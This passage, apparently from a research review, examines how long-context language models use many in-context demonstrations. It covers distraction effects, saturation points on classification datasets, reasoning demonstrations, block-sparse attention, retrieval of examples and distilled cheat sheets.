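One explanation is that irrelevant text distracts the model by using up what Anthropic's engineers call its attention budget. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave a similar explanation in 2025, according to The Decoder. Chroma's finding that near misses do more harm than unrelated text supports this. Chroma also cites a test in which models follow a fixed series of operations on a list. Padding the series with operations that cancel each other out reduced accuracy more than padding it with print commands.

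Du and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from distraction. On the addition task, Llama lost 59 points with about 7,000 tokens of essays as filler and 35 with 7,500 masked tokens. Mistral lost 44 points with the essays and 11 with the masked tokens. So the content of the filler may account for about two fifths of Llama's loss and three quarters of Mistral's. These figures are noisy (Llama did better with 15,000 masked tokens than with 7,500), but distraction seems to explain a good part, though not all, of the loss.

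Another explanation is position. A model encodes where each token is in the text, and masking the filler removes everything it could contribute without changing those positions, so the drop that remains must come from the distance. But distance between the information and the question cannot be the only cause. When Du and colleagues put 30,000 spaces before the whole problem, which kept the information and the question next to each other, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

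Position effects may come from the shortage of long training texts that Anthropic's engineers also blame. Even a long text rarely includes a question whose answer depends on one sentence far from the end. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this idea by training a version of Mistral 7B on artificial texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with questions that depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens each. These passages could be anywhere in the text, so the model had to learn that any position might matter. After this training, it largely overcame its weakness with information in the middle of the text. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. But the result mainly concerns finding information and is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning.

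The rise in MRCR scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fits the same explanation. Scores rose over the same range of lengths, so the earlier decline was not an unavoidable effect of long inputs. OpenAI attributes the new model to work on several stages of training but does not identify what improved its long-context scores. For finding information, the evidence now favors Amodei's view that developers can fix the problem through training over the selection view's prediction that irrelevant text will keep impairing performance at every window size. The evidence is weaker for reasoning over the whole input. Researchers could repeat the blank-space experiment on GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's paid service, but the masking experiment requires control over the model's attention, which OpenAI does not give outsiders.

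## Whether more demonstrations keep helping

Even a model that can use its whole context window may gain nothing from filling it with demonstrations. The effect of adding demonstrations depends mainly on the task. The largest and steadiest gains have come in sorting text into many categories. On translation, exam questions and mathematics, performance often stays flat or changes unevenly as demonstrations are added, and the pattern differs between models.

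### Sorting text into many categories

Bertsch and colleagues measured the effect of adding demonstrations in 2024, using five classification datasets with 6 to 151 categories each and the SAMSum summarization dataset. They tested versions of Llama 2 with windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models by today's standards. For each dataset they shuffled the training examples ten times, put the first n into the prompt, and averaged the accuracy on 250 test questions. The models could answer only with the name of a real category, so they could not lose points by inventing one.

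Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token model by 36.8 points on average across the five classification datasets, and by as much as 50.8 points on one of them. On Banking-77, the 4,000-token version of Llama 2 reached 56.4% at best, and the 80,000-token version reached 88.1%.

Most of the gain in accuracy came well before the context window was full. Bertsch and colleagues define a saturation point as the smallest number of examples at which a model reaches 95% of its best accuracy. The table shows the saturation points for the 80,000-token model, which they tested with up to about 2,000 examples. The last column divides each saturation point by the number of categories.

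| Dataset | Categories | Examples at saturation | Examples per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions, broad types) | 6 | 75 | 12.5 |
| TREC-fine (questions, narrow types) | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| NLU (requests to a home assistant) | 68 | 500 | 7.4 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 750 | 9.7 |
| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 1,000 | 6.6 |

The totals differ by a factor of 13, but the numbers per category differ only by a factor of two. That suggests a rule of thumb of about ten examples per category for this model, though the counts are rough because the experiment covered only certain prompt sizes. Bertsch and colleagues tested the link directly by deleting half the categories. The saturation point fell from 50% of the window to 23% on Clinic-150 and from 43% to 29% on Banking-77. It rose from 25% to 32% on TREC-fine, so the number of categories can't be the only cause.

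Other studies also found that scores rose with more examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open-weight models, all from the 2024 generation, on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2 72B's average score on four classification datasets and a shape-identification task rose from 36.4 at 1,000 tokens to 77.5 at 64,000, and stayed there at 128,000. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 randomly chosen examples from TREC-fine. Accuracy was still rising between 150 and 200 examples, or only three to four per category.

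Scores can also keep rising slowly over many demonstrations. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B levelled off on Banking-77 at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. That is several times the saturation point in the table, but a model at that point has reached 95% of its best score and can still improve.

Stronger models stop benefiting from additional examples sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy improved at first but soon stopped rising. The models were free to answer with made-up category names, and part of the improvement came from their doing so less often. A list of the 151 real names would teach a model which names to use in far fewer tokens. Upasani and colleagues saw a similar difference between Llama models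 of different sizes. The 70B model was ahead with few examples, the 8B model caught up as the prompt grew, and the 70B model's accuracy dropped at the largest prompt size.

The steady curves come partly from the choice of datasets. Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which models did badly from the start, such as Discovery, where a model must pick which of 174 linking words or phrases joins two sentences. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included it. One example of each link takes more than 10,000 tokens, and the tests used up to five, or about 50,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14%, and the other models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored close to zero. On Banking-77, by contrast, a version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token context window rose from 30.2% with one example per category to 70.4% with two and 77.2% with five. Seeing examples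 of every category is therefore not enough when the categories differ only subtly. An older model trained on the Discovery data reached 87%, so the task can be learned.

### Summaries, translation and yes-or-no questions

Outside large classification tasks, adding demonstrations helps much less. On the summarization dataset SAMSum, Bertsch and colleagues saw improvement up to at least 250 examples, but the 80,000-token model's best score for similarity to human-written summaries was only 1.3 points above the 4,000-token model's. Zou and colleagues also found that summaries improved at a slowing rate, translation and multiple-choice science questions gained little, and results on symbolic puzzles were inconsistent. Across 11 such tasks, including mathematics, Qwen2 72B averaged 48.0 at 1,000 tokens, 51.0 at 16,000 and 48.2 at 128,000.

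Baek and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, with six datasets for translation, three for summarization, four for reasoning and five for classification. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, starting with one example and repeatedly doubling the number.

To explain why scores levelled off as examples were added, they turned each example into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the volume that a set of examples encloses. In almost every dataset, 64 examples enclosed more than 80% of the volume of the full collection. This is a reasonable explanation for translation, where the examples mainly need to cover the range of sentences. It is weaker for Banking-77, because 64 examples cannot include all 77 categories. The volume measures how varied the questions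 are, so a set can enclose most of it while leaving out many of the answers.

Long prompts should help a model translate into languages that are rare in its training data. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, using Javanese and Sundanese and two small models with million-token windows. They increased the total length of the examples from 128 tokens to about a million. Quality improved until the examples filled roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, then levelled off, and fell in the last half of the window. The average gain on their measure of overlap with human translations was about 0.04.

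Instructions and replies written only in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of paired translations. Because these texts contained no translations, the models may have benefited mainly from seeing more of the language.

Tasks with only two or three possible answers give the most contradictory results. In the QNLI test, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *AdapShot* that Qwen2.5 7B scored 20.3% with no examples, 54.1% with 8, 78.0% with 256 and 66.7% with 1,024. But Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) found in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* that a few representative examples matched or beat larger sets on QNLI and two similar datasets.

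Differences in scoring may explain much of the conflict. Ou and colleagues counted only exact matches, so examples could raise the score just by showing the model what an answer looks like. Random guessing on QNLI scores about 50%, so a model that scores 20.3% must often be replying in the wrong format. Dikaios and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, which ruled out formatting errors. The two groups also used different models, and Dikaios and colleagues found that the best number of examples varied by model and dataset.

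### Why scores can fall

Adding correct examples to a prompt can lower accuracy, even though an extra one should at worst be useless. To separate the effect of length from that of new information, Baek and colleagues repeated examples once they had used up a dataset. Although the repeats added no new information, accuracy generally began to decline once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window. The drop was especially large on short news summaries and on puzzles that involve working out dates or tracking objects.

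In tests by Zou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's average score on the 11 non-classification tasks fell from 54.4 at 64,000 tokens to 18.6 at 128,000. With the longest prompts, its mathematical reasoning got stuck in loops, and it made mistakes in arithmetic that it had done correctly with shorter prompts, such as giving 42 instead of 36 for the number of ways to choose two items from nine. Zou and colleagues suspect the model had too little training on long texts, since the long examples in one stage of its training averaged only about 38,000 tokens. Qwen2 72B's performance dropped little on the same prompts. In the translation study, one of the two models also began to write much longer outputs near its limit.

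These are failures of effective length. They limit how many demonstrations a particular model can use, but another model may be able to use more.

### Worked solutions

The effect of adding reasoning demonstrations depends more on the model. Zou and colleagues found that extra mathematics examples helped only when they included worked solutions and the model was strong. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

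The ordinary models improved steadily on classification as demonstrations were added, but their results on reasoning tasks were unstable. On competition geometry problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% with 16 demonstrations, 22.2% with 32 and 32.8% with 90. With 32, accuracy varied by about 8 points (one standard deviation) when only the order of the demonstrations changed. The larger Llama 3.3 70B also lost accuracy on mathematics as demonstrations were added.

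Reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B improved consistently on mathematics with more demonstrations. Qwen3 14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning per question. When Chung and colleagues switched off its reasoning, it scored only 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

The pattern in the full results is less regular than in that comparison. The table gives accuracy with the demonstrations in their original order. DetectiveQA consists of questions about detective novels.

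| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3 14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3 14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3 14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

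On geometry, Qwen3 14B improves only between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and GPT-5.2 doesn't improve at all. GPT-5.2 improves steadily only on DetectiveQA. The DetectiveQA scores suggest a test of 154 questions, so its 5.2-point gain would be eight more correct answers. Chung and colleagues also tested Qwen3 14B on a new set of number theory demonstrations, averaging its scores over five random orders. The average rose more smoothly, from 86.3% to 91.2%.

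It is unclear how much the models learned from the solutions. Chung and colleagues replaced every worked solution in the geometry prompts with the one from the first demonstration, but kept all the questions and final answers. With 128 demonstrations, this lowered Qwen3 14B from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3 8B from 67.0% to 65.8%. They take the drop as evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations, which seems right for part of the gain. But even with mismatched solutions, going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3 14B by 3.6 points, about half its usual gain, and Qwen3 8B by 8.1 points, most of its usual gain.

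A more surprising result also supports this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% on geometry when given 16 solutions from the dataset, and 35.6% when given 16 solutions it had written itself, all with wrong answers. The model can hardly have learned the right answers from those solutions. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

The order of the demonstrations also affects results. In classification, Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters less as examples are added. Reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling 10. The exception was grouping examples by category, which lowered one model's score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. Chung and colleagues report the opposite trend for reasoning demonstrations, where order affects results more as the number of demonstrations grows.

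They attribute this to abrupt changes of subject between demonstrations. They represent each demonstration as a point eᵢ in a space of meanings and measure the angle between the steps from eᵢ₋₁ to eᵢ and from eᵢ to eᵢ₊₁. Orders with smaller total angles, and so smoother transitions, tended to give higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.55).

Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations does not always grow with their number. On geometry, GPT-5.2's scores with a smooth order and a deliberately jumpy order of the same demonstrations differed by 7.7 points with 16 demonstrations but only 0.6 points with 128. Its best geometry score in these experiments, 81.2%, came from 16 demonstrations in a smooth order, and it never scored above 76.0% with any arrangement of 128.

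Two other studies from 2026 found that accuracy peaked early. Upasani and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B reasoning demonstrations for graduate-level science questions, and accuracy was highest with four. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* reports that adding good worked examples helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

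The curves differ largely because demonstrations can help in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues separated in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). In task recognition, the model uses the look of the inputs and answers to identify a task it already knows. A few film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" are enough to show that the task is to judge sentiment, even if some are marked wrongly. In task learning, the model learns a new connection between inputs and answers from the pairs themselves. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the answers with symbols that had no obvious meaning. They found that task recognition improved little with more demonstrations or larger models, while task learning improved considerably with both.

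*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) shows that the benefit of more demonstrations can depend on the task. On a task that drew on knowledge the model already had, one demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 70%, and more added little. On a task that required a new way of categorizing things, accuracy climbed gradually and passed 80% only after more than seven demonstrations.

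Known tasks can also interfere with learning new ones. In an experiment from *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Lin and Lee, the sign (?) means "add the two numbers, then add one". With no examples, the model's response was a request for the rule. With two, it used ordinary addition, and with eight it applied the new rule. A single example rules out ordinary addition, so the extra ones were needed to overcome the model's bias toward it. Lin and Lee's theory also allows performance to peak early, dip, and rise again much later as examples are added, so an experiment that stops at the dip could miss the later gain.

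Several earlier results fit this account. When Baek and colleagues gave some demonstrations wrong answers, this did little harm as long as fewer than a quarter were wrong, although translation into rare languages suffered more. A model that can already do a task depends less on the answers in its demonstrations. Baek and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,500 additional examples per task, which raised its average score from 57.4 to 60.1. Those examples could contain only information already in the model or the original set, so they probably helped the model use information it already had. Even at its best, the enlarged set took up less than 3% of the context window.

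The same account explains why the stronger models levelled off early on Clinic-150. A model that learned the meaning of "rollover 401k" in training can predict what belongs in that category without an example, so the task is mostly recognition. If arbitrary codes replaced the category names, the model would have to learn the categories from the demonstrations, and its accuracy should keep rising for longer as more are added.

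### How many examples a new task requires

When a model must learn a task from scratch, it needs a minimum number of examples, however much the model improves. If the 77 categories of Banking-77 were named with meaningless codes, the model would need at least one example of each category to know what its code covers, or 77 examples in all. If the examples were chosen at random and every category were equally common, 74 examples, as many as GPT-3's window could hold, would miss about 29 categories. Covering all 77 would take about 380 examples on average, or some 10,400 tokens.

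Fitting a line in d dimensions makes the limit exact. Suppose that each example gives d numbers and a result, and that the rule is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

with d unknown coefficients w. Each example supplies one equation. With fewer than d examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit all of them perfectly and give different answers to most new questions. With d examples that don't repeat one another, only one set fits. If the results contain random errors, more than d are necessary for a good estimate.

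*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that when a prompt contains too few examples, longer reasoning settles on an answer that is still wrong, and only more examples reduce the error. A model needs fewer examples if it has prior information about the rule. Far fewer than d examples may suffice if the model has the information that only three of the coefficients differ from zero, and it needs no examples if it already has the full rule.

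For the line, the prompt grows with the square of d, because the number of examples and the length of each both grow in proportion to d. At four tokens per number, 100 dimensions require about 40,000 tokens, and 500 dimensions fill a million-token window. Selecting a few relevant examples doesn't help, because fewer than d examples leave the coefficients undetermined. All d examples are still needed, but they don't have to be in the prompt. A short program could read the 500 examples from a file, solve for the coefficients, and give the model only those coefficients, which take about 2,000 tokens.

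In classification, once a store contains examples of every category, a particular question may depend on only a few of them. Two experiments support this. Bertsch and colleagues lost little accuracy when they stopped distant demonstrations from attending to one another, and Zou and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they removed the examples most similar to the question.

### Results from newer models

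Studies of more recent models mostly use very short prompts. *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 models on classifying plots from experiments that engineers use to tune quantum computers. The task is unfamiliar, and each kind of experiment has five types of result. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 with no examples and 84.7 with five. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model, went from 49.2 to 81.5. Five examples can show each type once, so under the sample-size argument, a model that learns well from a single case should improve by about this much.

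All five Qwen3.5 models in the same test did best with one example and got worse with more. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, had the lowest peak score, 34.9. With so few examples, the models are unlikely to have got worse because they ran out of room in the context window. They apparently differ in how well they learn from demonstrations, and the larger models are not consistently better at it.

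Adding examples has little effect on some other tasks. In *M³P-R1* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for planning movements, and going from one example to two or four brought small or inconsistent gains. Four examples may be too few for such a complex task. More examples can also help beyond text. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) found that two leading video models, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, made fewer errors on visual tasks as they received more examples.

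The most recent closed model tested with more than a handful of demonstrations in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, which was given 128 reasoning demonstrations. It is several releases older than GPT-6 Astra, which handles similar items in very long prompts far better. Newer models may therefore show the declines seen in older ones only at much longer prompt lengths, or not at all. Handling long prompts better would not by itself make additional demonstrations help on tasks such as Clinic-150, where strong models had already stopped improving in 2024.

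## Whether the demonstrations must all stay in the prompt

More demonstrations may help only because a larger set is more likely to contain a few that resemble the current question. If so, a short prompt with only those few should work about as well as a long one. Researchers have tested this by preventing examples from influencing one another, by sending only selected examples, and by replacing the examples with a written summary.

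### Keeping the examples apart

In an ordinary prompt, each example attends to all the examples before it. What the model stores for the 500th example can therefore reflect the other 499, which might help it work out where one category ends and another begins. Bertsch and colleagues suspected that long prompts help for a simpler reason: the model can look up relevant examples when it reaches the question. If so, cutting the links between distant examples should do little harm. They cut them in this way:

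1. Divide the examples into blocks of equal size.
2. Let each example attend to earlier examples in its own block, to the two blocks before it, and to the first block of the prompt.
3. Prevent it from attending to anything else.
4. Let the question attend to every example in every block.

The first block stays available because models direct much of their attention to the start of a text, whatever it contains, and perform poorly when they can't attend to it. With blocks of 50 examples, each example attends to at most 199 others, about 5,500 tokens in Banking-77, however long the prompt is.

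On Banking-77, the 32,000-token version of Llama 2 reached 95% of its unrestricted-attention accuracy with blocks of 50 examples, and the other datasets needed blocks of roughly the same size. Bertsch and colleagues also tried several attention patterns on the 80,000-token version to find out which links between examples matter, using 500 Banking-77 examples in blocks of 50.

| What each block attends to | Accuracy |
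|---|---|
| All earlier examples (ordinary attention) | 80.0% |
| Itself only | 18.7% |
| Itself and the block before it | 51.2% |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2% |
| Itself, the first block and the block before it | 75.1% |
| Itself, the first block and the two blocks before it | 77.5% |

Accuracy also depended on block size. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy was close to zero, and a prompt with many such blocks did worse than a prompt with only one. With larger blocks, adding more blocks raised accuracy sharply, even though each example still had the same number of other examples in its block. The longer prompt therefore helped mainly by giving the model more examples to use when answering the question.

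This is good evidence that the model looks up examples, but the separation is incomplete. A model has dozens of layers, and at each layer information can move another two blocks along the prompt, so distant examples can still influence one another indirectly. The pattern with only the first block prevents this, and it scored 62.2%. Some of that loss is probably because the model never encountered such a pattern in training. Zou and colleagues also object that the experiment covers only classification. The question still attended to every example, so all 500 had to be in the prompt.

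### Loading only some of the blocks

If each block depends only on its neighbors and the first block, an application can process the blocks once, store the results, and load only the ones a question needs. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It processes all the examples in blocks of 50, using the attention pattern above, and stores each block's key-value cache. For each question, a search picks the most relevant 30% of the blocks. The system joins their caches, renumbers the positions to form one continuous text, and lets the question attend to the combined cache.

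With Llama 3.1 8B and a pool of 90,000 tokens (2,400 to 3,450 examples), this method averaged 90% on the same five classification datasets, against 91% for the full prompt. With Llama 2 and a pool of 30,000 tokens, the method and the full prompt both averaged 84%. With Llama 2, the method took less than half as long to answer as a full cached prompt, but with Llama 3.1, whose cache is more compact, it saved only about 12% of the time. The method doesn't reduce storage, and the cache for the 90,000-token pool takes up 11 gigabytes.

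The design also helps anyone with a short window, because adding new examples requires processing only one more block and the pool can in principle be larger than the window. Xiao and colleagues did not test a pool that large, since both of theirs would have fit into the windows of the models they used.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the examples are grouped. When Xiao and colleagues put similar examples in the same block, accuracy on Banking-77 fell from 82.0% to 69.6%, though they had expected that this grouping might help the search. Bertsch and colleagues had seen a similar loss when they sorted a long prompt by category. An example apparently has to be processed near examples of other categories to be useful, which may also be why very small blocks fail.

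On other kinds of task the results are mixed. Ou and colleagues ran the block method on Qwen2.5 7B and compared it with ordinary prompts of 256 to 1,024 examples. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the block method scored 34.3%, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary prompt with 512 examples. It also did worse on another mathematics test and on questions about everyday physics. But on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 73.7%, compared with 45.6% for the best ordinary prompt. Such a large difference between two similar tests suggests that formatting or some other detail affected the scores.

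Ou and colleagues' system, AdapShot, processes each example separately and adds the most relevant ones until the model seems confident enough to answer. It scored 64.9% on GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero scores that Bertsch and colleagues got from tiny blocks. The result also conflicts with *APE* (2025), which reports that processing examples separately made Llama 2 7B worse, especially on GSM8K. Ou and colleagues used a newer model and corrected the stored positions, but they don't show that either change explains the different results.

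In all these systems, the question attends to everything loaded for it in a single pass. Yamaguchi, Chijiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models*, avoided even that. They split the examples into K groups, put each group into a separate prompt with the same question, and combined the predictions:

p(y | all groups, question) ∝ p(y | group 1, question)^w₁ × … × p(y | group K, question)^w_K

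Here y is a possible next token of the answer, and the weights w add up to 1. Groups whose examples resemble the question get more weight. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a token is ruled out if any heavily weighted group gives it a very low probability.

The method came close to the accuracy of the full prompt and sometimes exceeded it. Yamaguchi and colleagues used examples containing images, which take so many tokens that 32 examples filled about 85,000. However, splitting the examples into groups could lose little accuracy. On the task they break down in full, one model scored 56.9% with 8 examples and 58.9% with 32, so a group of eight already provided nearly all of the benefit.

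### Choosing examples for each question

Retrieval is the more common way to shorten the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. On Banking-77, retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

The decline occurs because a long random prompt already contains many of the examples that a search would find. A single random example has about a 1 in 77 chance of coming from the right category, but 1,500 random examples include about 19 from each category. Retrieval also runs out of good matches, and once no remaining example shares an important word with the question, the system fills the rest of the prompt at random. Golchin and colleagues saw both effects on TREC-fine, where adding similar examples beyond the first 50 hardly changed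 accuracy, while adding random ones kept improving it.

Baek and colleagues found that careful selection seldom beats a random draw in a very long prompt. Selection matters little there because the long prompt already contains the useful examples, but it can still matter a great deal in a short prompt. The relevant test of whether long windows are needed compares a short prompt of selected examples with a long prompt of random ones. Bertsch and colleagues' results allow that comparison for Llama 2, and the table gives the best accuracy in each condition.

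| Dataset | 4,000-token window, random | 4,000-token window, retrieved | 80,000-token window, random | 80,000-token window, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 82.3% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| TREC-fine | 61.4% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| NLU | 76.9% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Banking-77 | 56.4% | 93.2% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 60.9% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 93.8% |

The short window with retrieval did better than the long window with random examples on every dataset except Clinic-150, averaging 88.1% against 86.4% across the five. Using the long window with retrieval added about three points on average to the short window's score, but less than one point on Banking-77, or two of the 250 test questions.

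The comparison gives retrieval one advantage, because the search could draw on the whole training set while the random prompt held at most about 2,000 examples. Xiao and colleagues removed this advantage by giving both methods the same pool. On these tasks, the full 90,000-token prompt scored 91% with Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieving 30% of the examples also scored 91%, and retrieving 10%, or about 9,000 tokens, scored 90%.

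An ordinary prompt cache doesn't help with examples chosen anew for each question, so Golchin and colleagues propose keeping most of the examples fixed. In a prompt of 100 examples, 80 are chosen at random and reused for every question, so the application can cache them, and the other 20 are those most similar to the question. On four datasets, this matched or beat the best alternative, with as little as a tenth of the computation needed when every example is retrieved. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the whole set fixed. They chose a small set of examples that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same direction during training as the full dataset would. Across nine datasets and prompts of 4 to 128 examples, their sets beat random ones by about 4% on two large open models and about 2% on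 five commercial ones.

### When similar examples are not enough

Retrieval works only if the useful examples are the ones that resemble the question. Zou and colleagues devised a measure of how far a task depends on them. For each question, they removed the 10% of examples most similar to it and recorded the score, then did the same with the least similar 10%. Their ratio is

score without the least similar examples ÷ score without the most similar examples,

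averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% without the dissimilar examples and 64% without the similar ones, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that losing the similar examples does no more harm than losing the others.

Every classification task Zou and colleagues measured had a ratio above 1, although the ratio was only moderately high for one about relationships between speakers in a dialogue. A puzzle about naming a shape from its drawing instructions, which is close to classification, also had a ratio above 1. Mathematics, summarization and science questions had ratios near 1. Removing similar examples might simply remove the correct category from the prompt, so they repeated the test with replacements from the same category that were unlike the question. The effect shrank, but classification still had the higher ratios. On Banking-77 and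 Clinic-150, two large models did almost as well with only the most similar 10% of examples as with the full set, and at 64,000 tokens there was practically no difference.

Zou and colleagues call the tasks with a ratio near 1 "all-sample learning", because they think these tasks require a model to learn from all the examples. The ratio can't establish that, since it would also be near 1 if the model ignored the examples. They checked for this by filling longer prompts either with new examples or with copies of the ones from the 1,000-token prompt. On multiple-choice science questions and on sorting words alphabetically, copies worked as well as new examples, so Llama 3.1 70B learned nothing from the extra examples. New examples did help with mathematics, summarization and science questions that came with explanations. For those tasks, a few examples chosen by shared words may well be a poor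 substitute for a long prompt, but it doesn't follow that the model needs every example, or needs them all at once.

Chung and colleagues tested retrieval on reasoning demonstrations. For each question, they built one prompt from the examples whose questions were closest in meaning and another from those furthest away, then averaged the results over five models. The closest examples worked better on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, they did consistently worse than the most distant examples or the original, unselected set. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports a similar result for GSM8K, where demonstrations chosen by similarity were no more reliable than random ones and in some settings clearly worse.

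Chung and colleagues attribute this to problems that look alike but require different methods. Two questions about a triangle inscribed in a circle may share nearly all their words, but one may need similar triangles and the other trigonometry. When the worked solution to one is the demonstration for the other, the model follows the wrong method. In classification, by contrast, questions that look alike usually have the same label.

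These results are evidence against choosing examples by the wording of their questions, but they don't show that every short selection fails. Honda, Murakami and Zhang cite a study by Wan and colleagues in which a small number of influential demonstrations matched a full many-shot prompt. In Chung and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-5.2 also did best on geometry with only 16 well-ordered demonstrations. But influential examples are harder to find than similar ones, because finding them requires testing examples on questions with known answers.

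### Replacing the examples with a summary

If what a model learns from examples can be put into words, writing it down once may be enough. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, tested this with GPT-4.1. They gave the model 100 or 150 examples of a task, each with an explanation of the answer, and told it to prepare for a test in which it could no longer see them. They asked it to identify the examples it found most difficult and write a cheat sheet covering only those. For each test question, the prompt then contained only the sheet and two examples to show the answer format.

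The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. They included evaluating logical expressions, finding errors in translations, judging what caused an event and recommending films. The table gives average accuracy over eight of them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples retrieved by shared words | 86.9% | 2,024 |
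| 8 examples retrieved by similar meaning | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| 8 examples retrieved to match different aspects of the question | 89.0% | 2,329 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The long prompt scored 3.9 points higher than eight random examples, and the cheat sheet scored 2.9 points higher. The sheet therefore kept about three quarters of the gain with a prompt one twentieth as long. Retrieval by meaning kept about half. The difference between the sheet and the best retrieval method is too small to show that either is better. The eight tests contain 787 questions, so a point is about eight questions, and rewording the instructions for writing the sheet lowered its average by about a point. A longer, textbook-style sheet did slightly worse than the concise one.

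These eight tasks are a favorable selection. Honda and colleagues first tried many-shot prompts on all the reasoning tasks from an earlier study, and kept only those on which the long prompt beat eight examples by more than one point. This makes sense for their purpose, since a summary can preserve a gain only if the long prompt produces one. No test of mathematics or graduate-level science met this criterion, and GPT-4.1 did worse on those tests with the long prompt than with eight examples. The result therefore applies to puzzles with their own conventions.

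The sheet for film recommendation includes advice to pick the most famous title from the same decade and genre, and a list of 15 films that are "*very* often correct", such as *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Toy Story*. The knowledge it preserves is more about how the test works than about films. It fits easily on a page, and a model with 150 examples in its window probably learned the same patterns.

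The cheat sheet failed on a task in which the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence doesn't settle it. When someone meets a director at "their office", the expected answer is "ambiguous". But the sheet included advice to use knowledge of the world, which points to the director, since such meetings usually take place in the director's office. With the sheet, the model kept choosing the likelier person. Honda and colleagues read the sheet and saw the problem. They deleted the advice and added an instruction to ignore common sense, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The fix was easy, but it required a person who understood the task. The researchers suspect that models have particular trouble writing down rules that contradict common sense.

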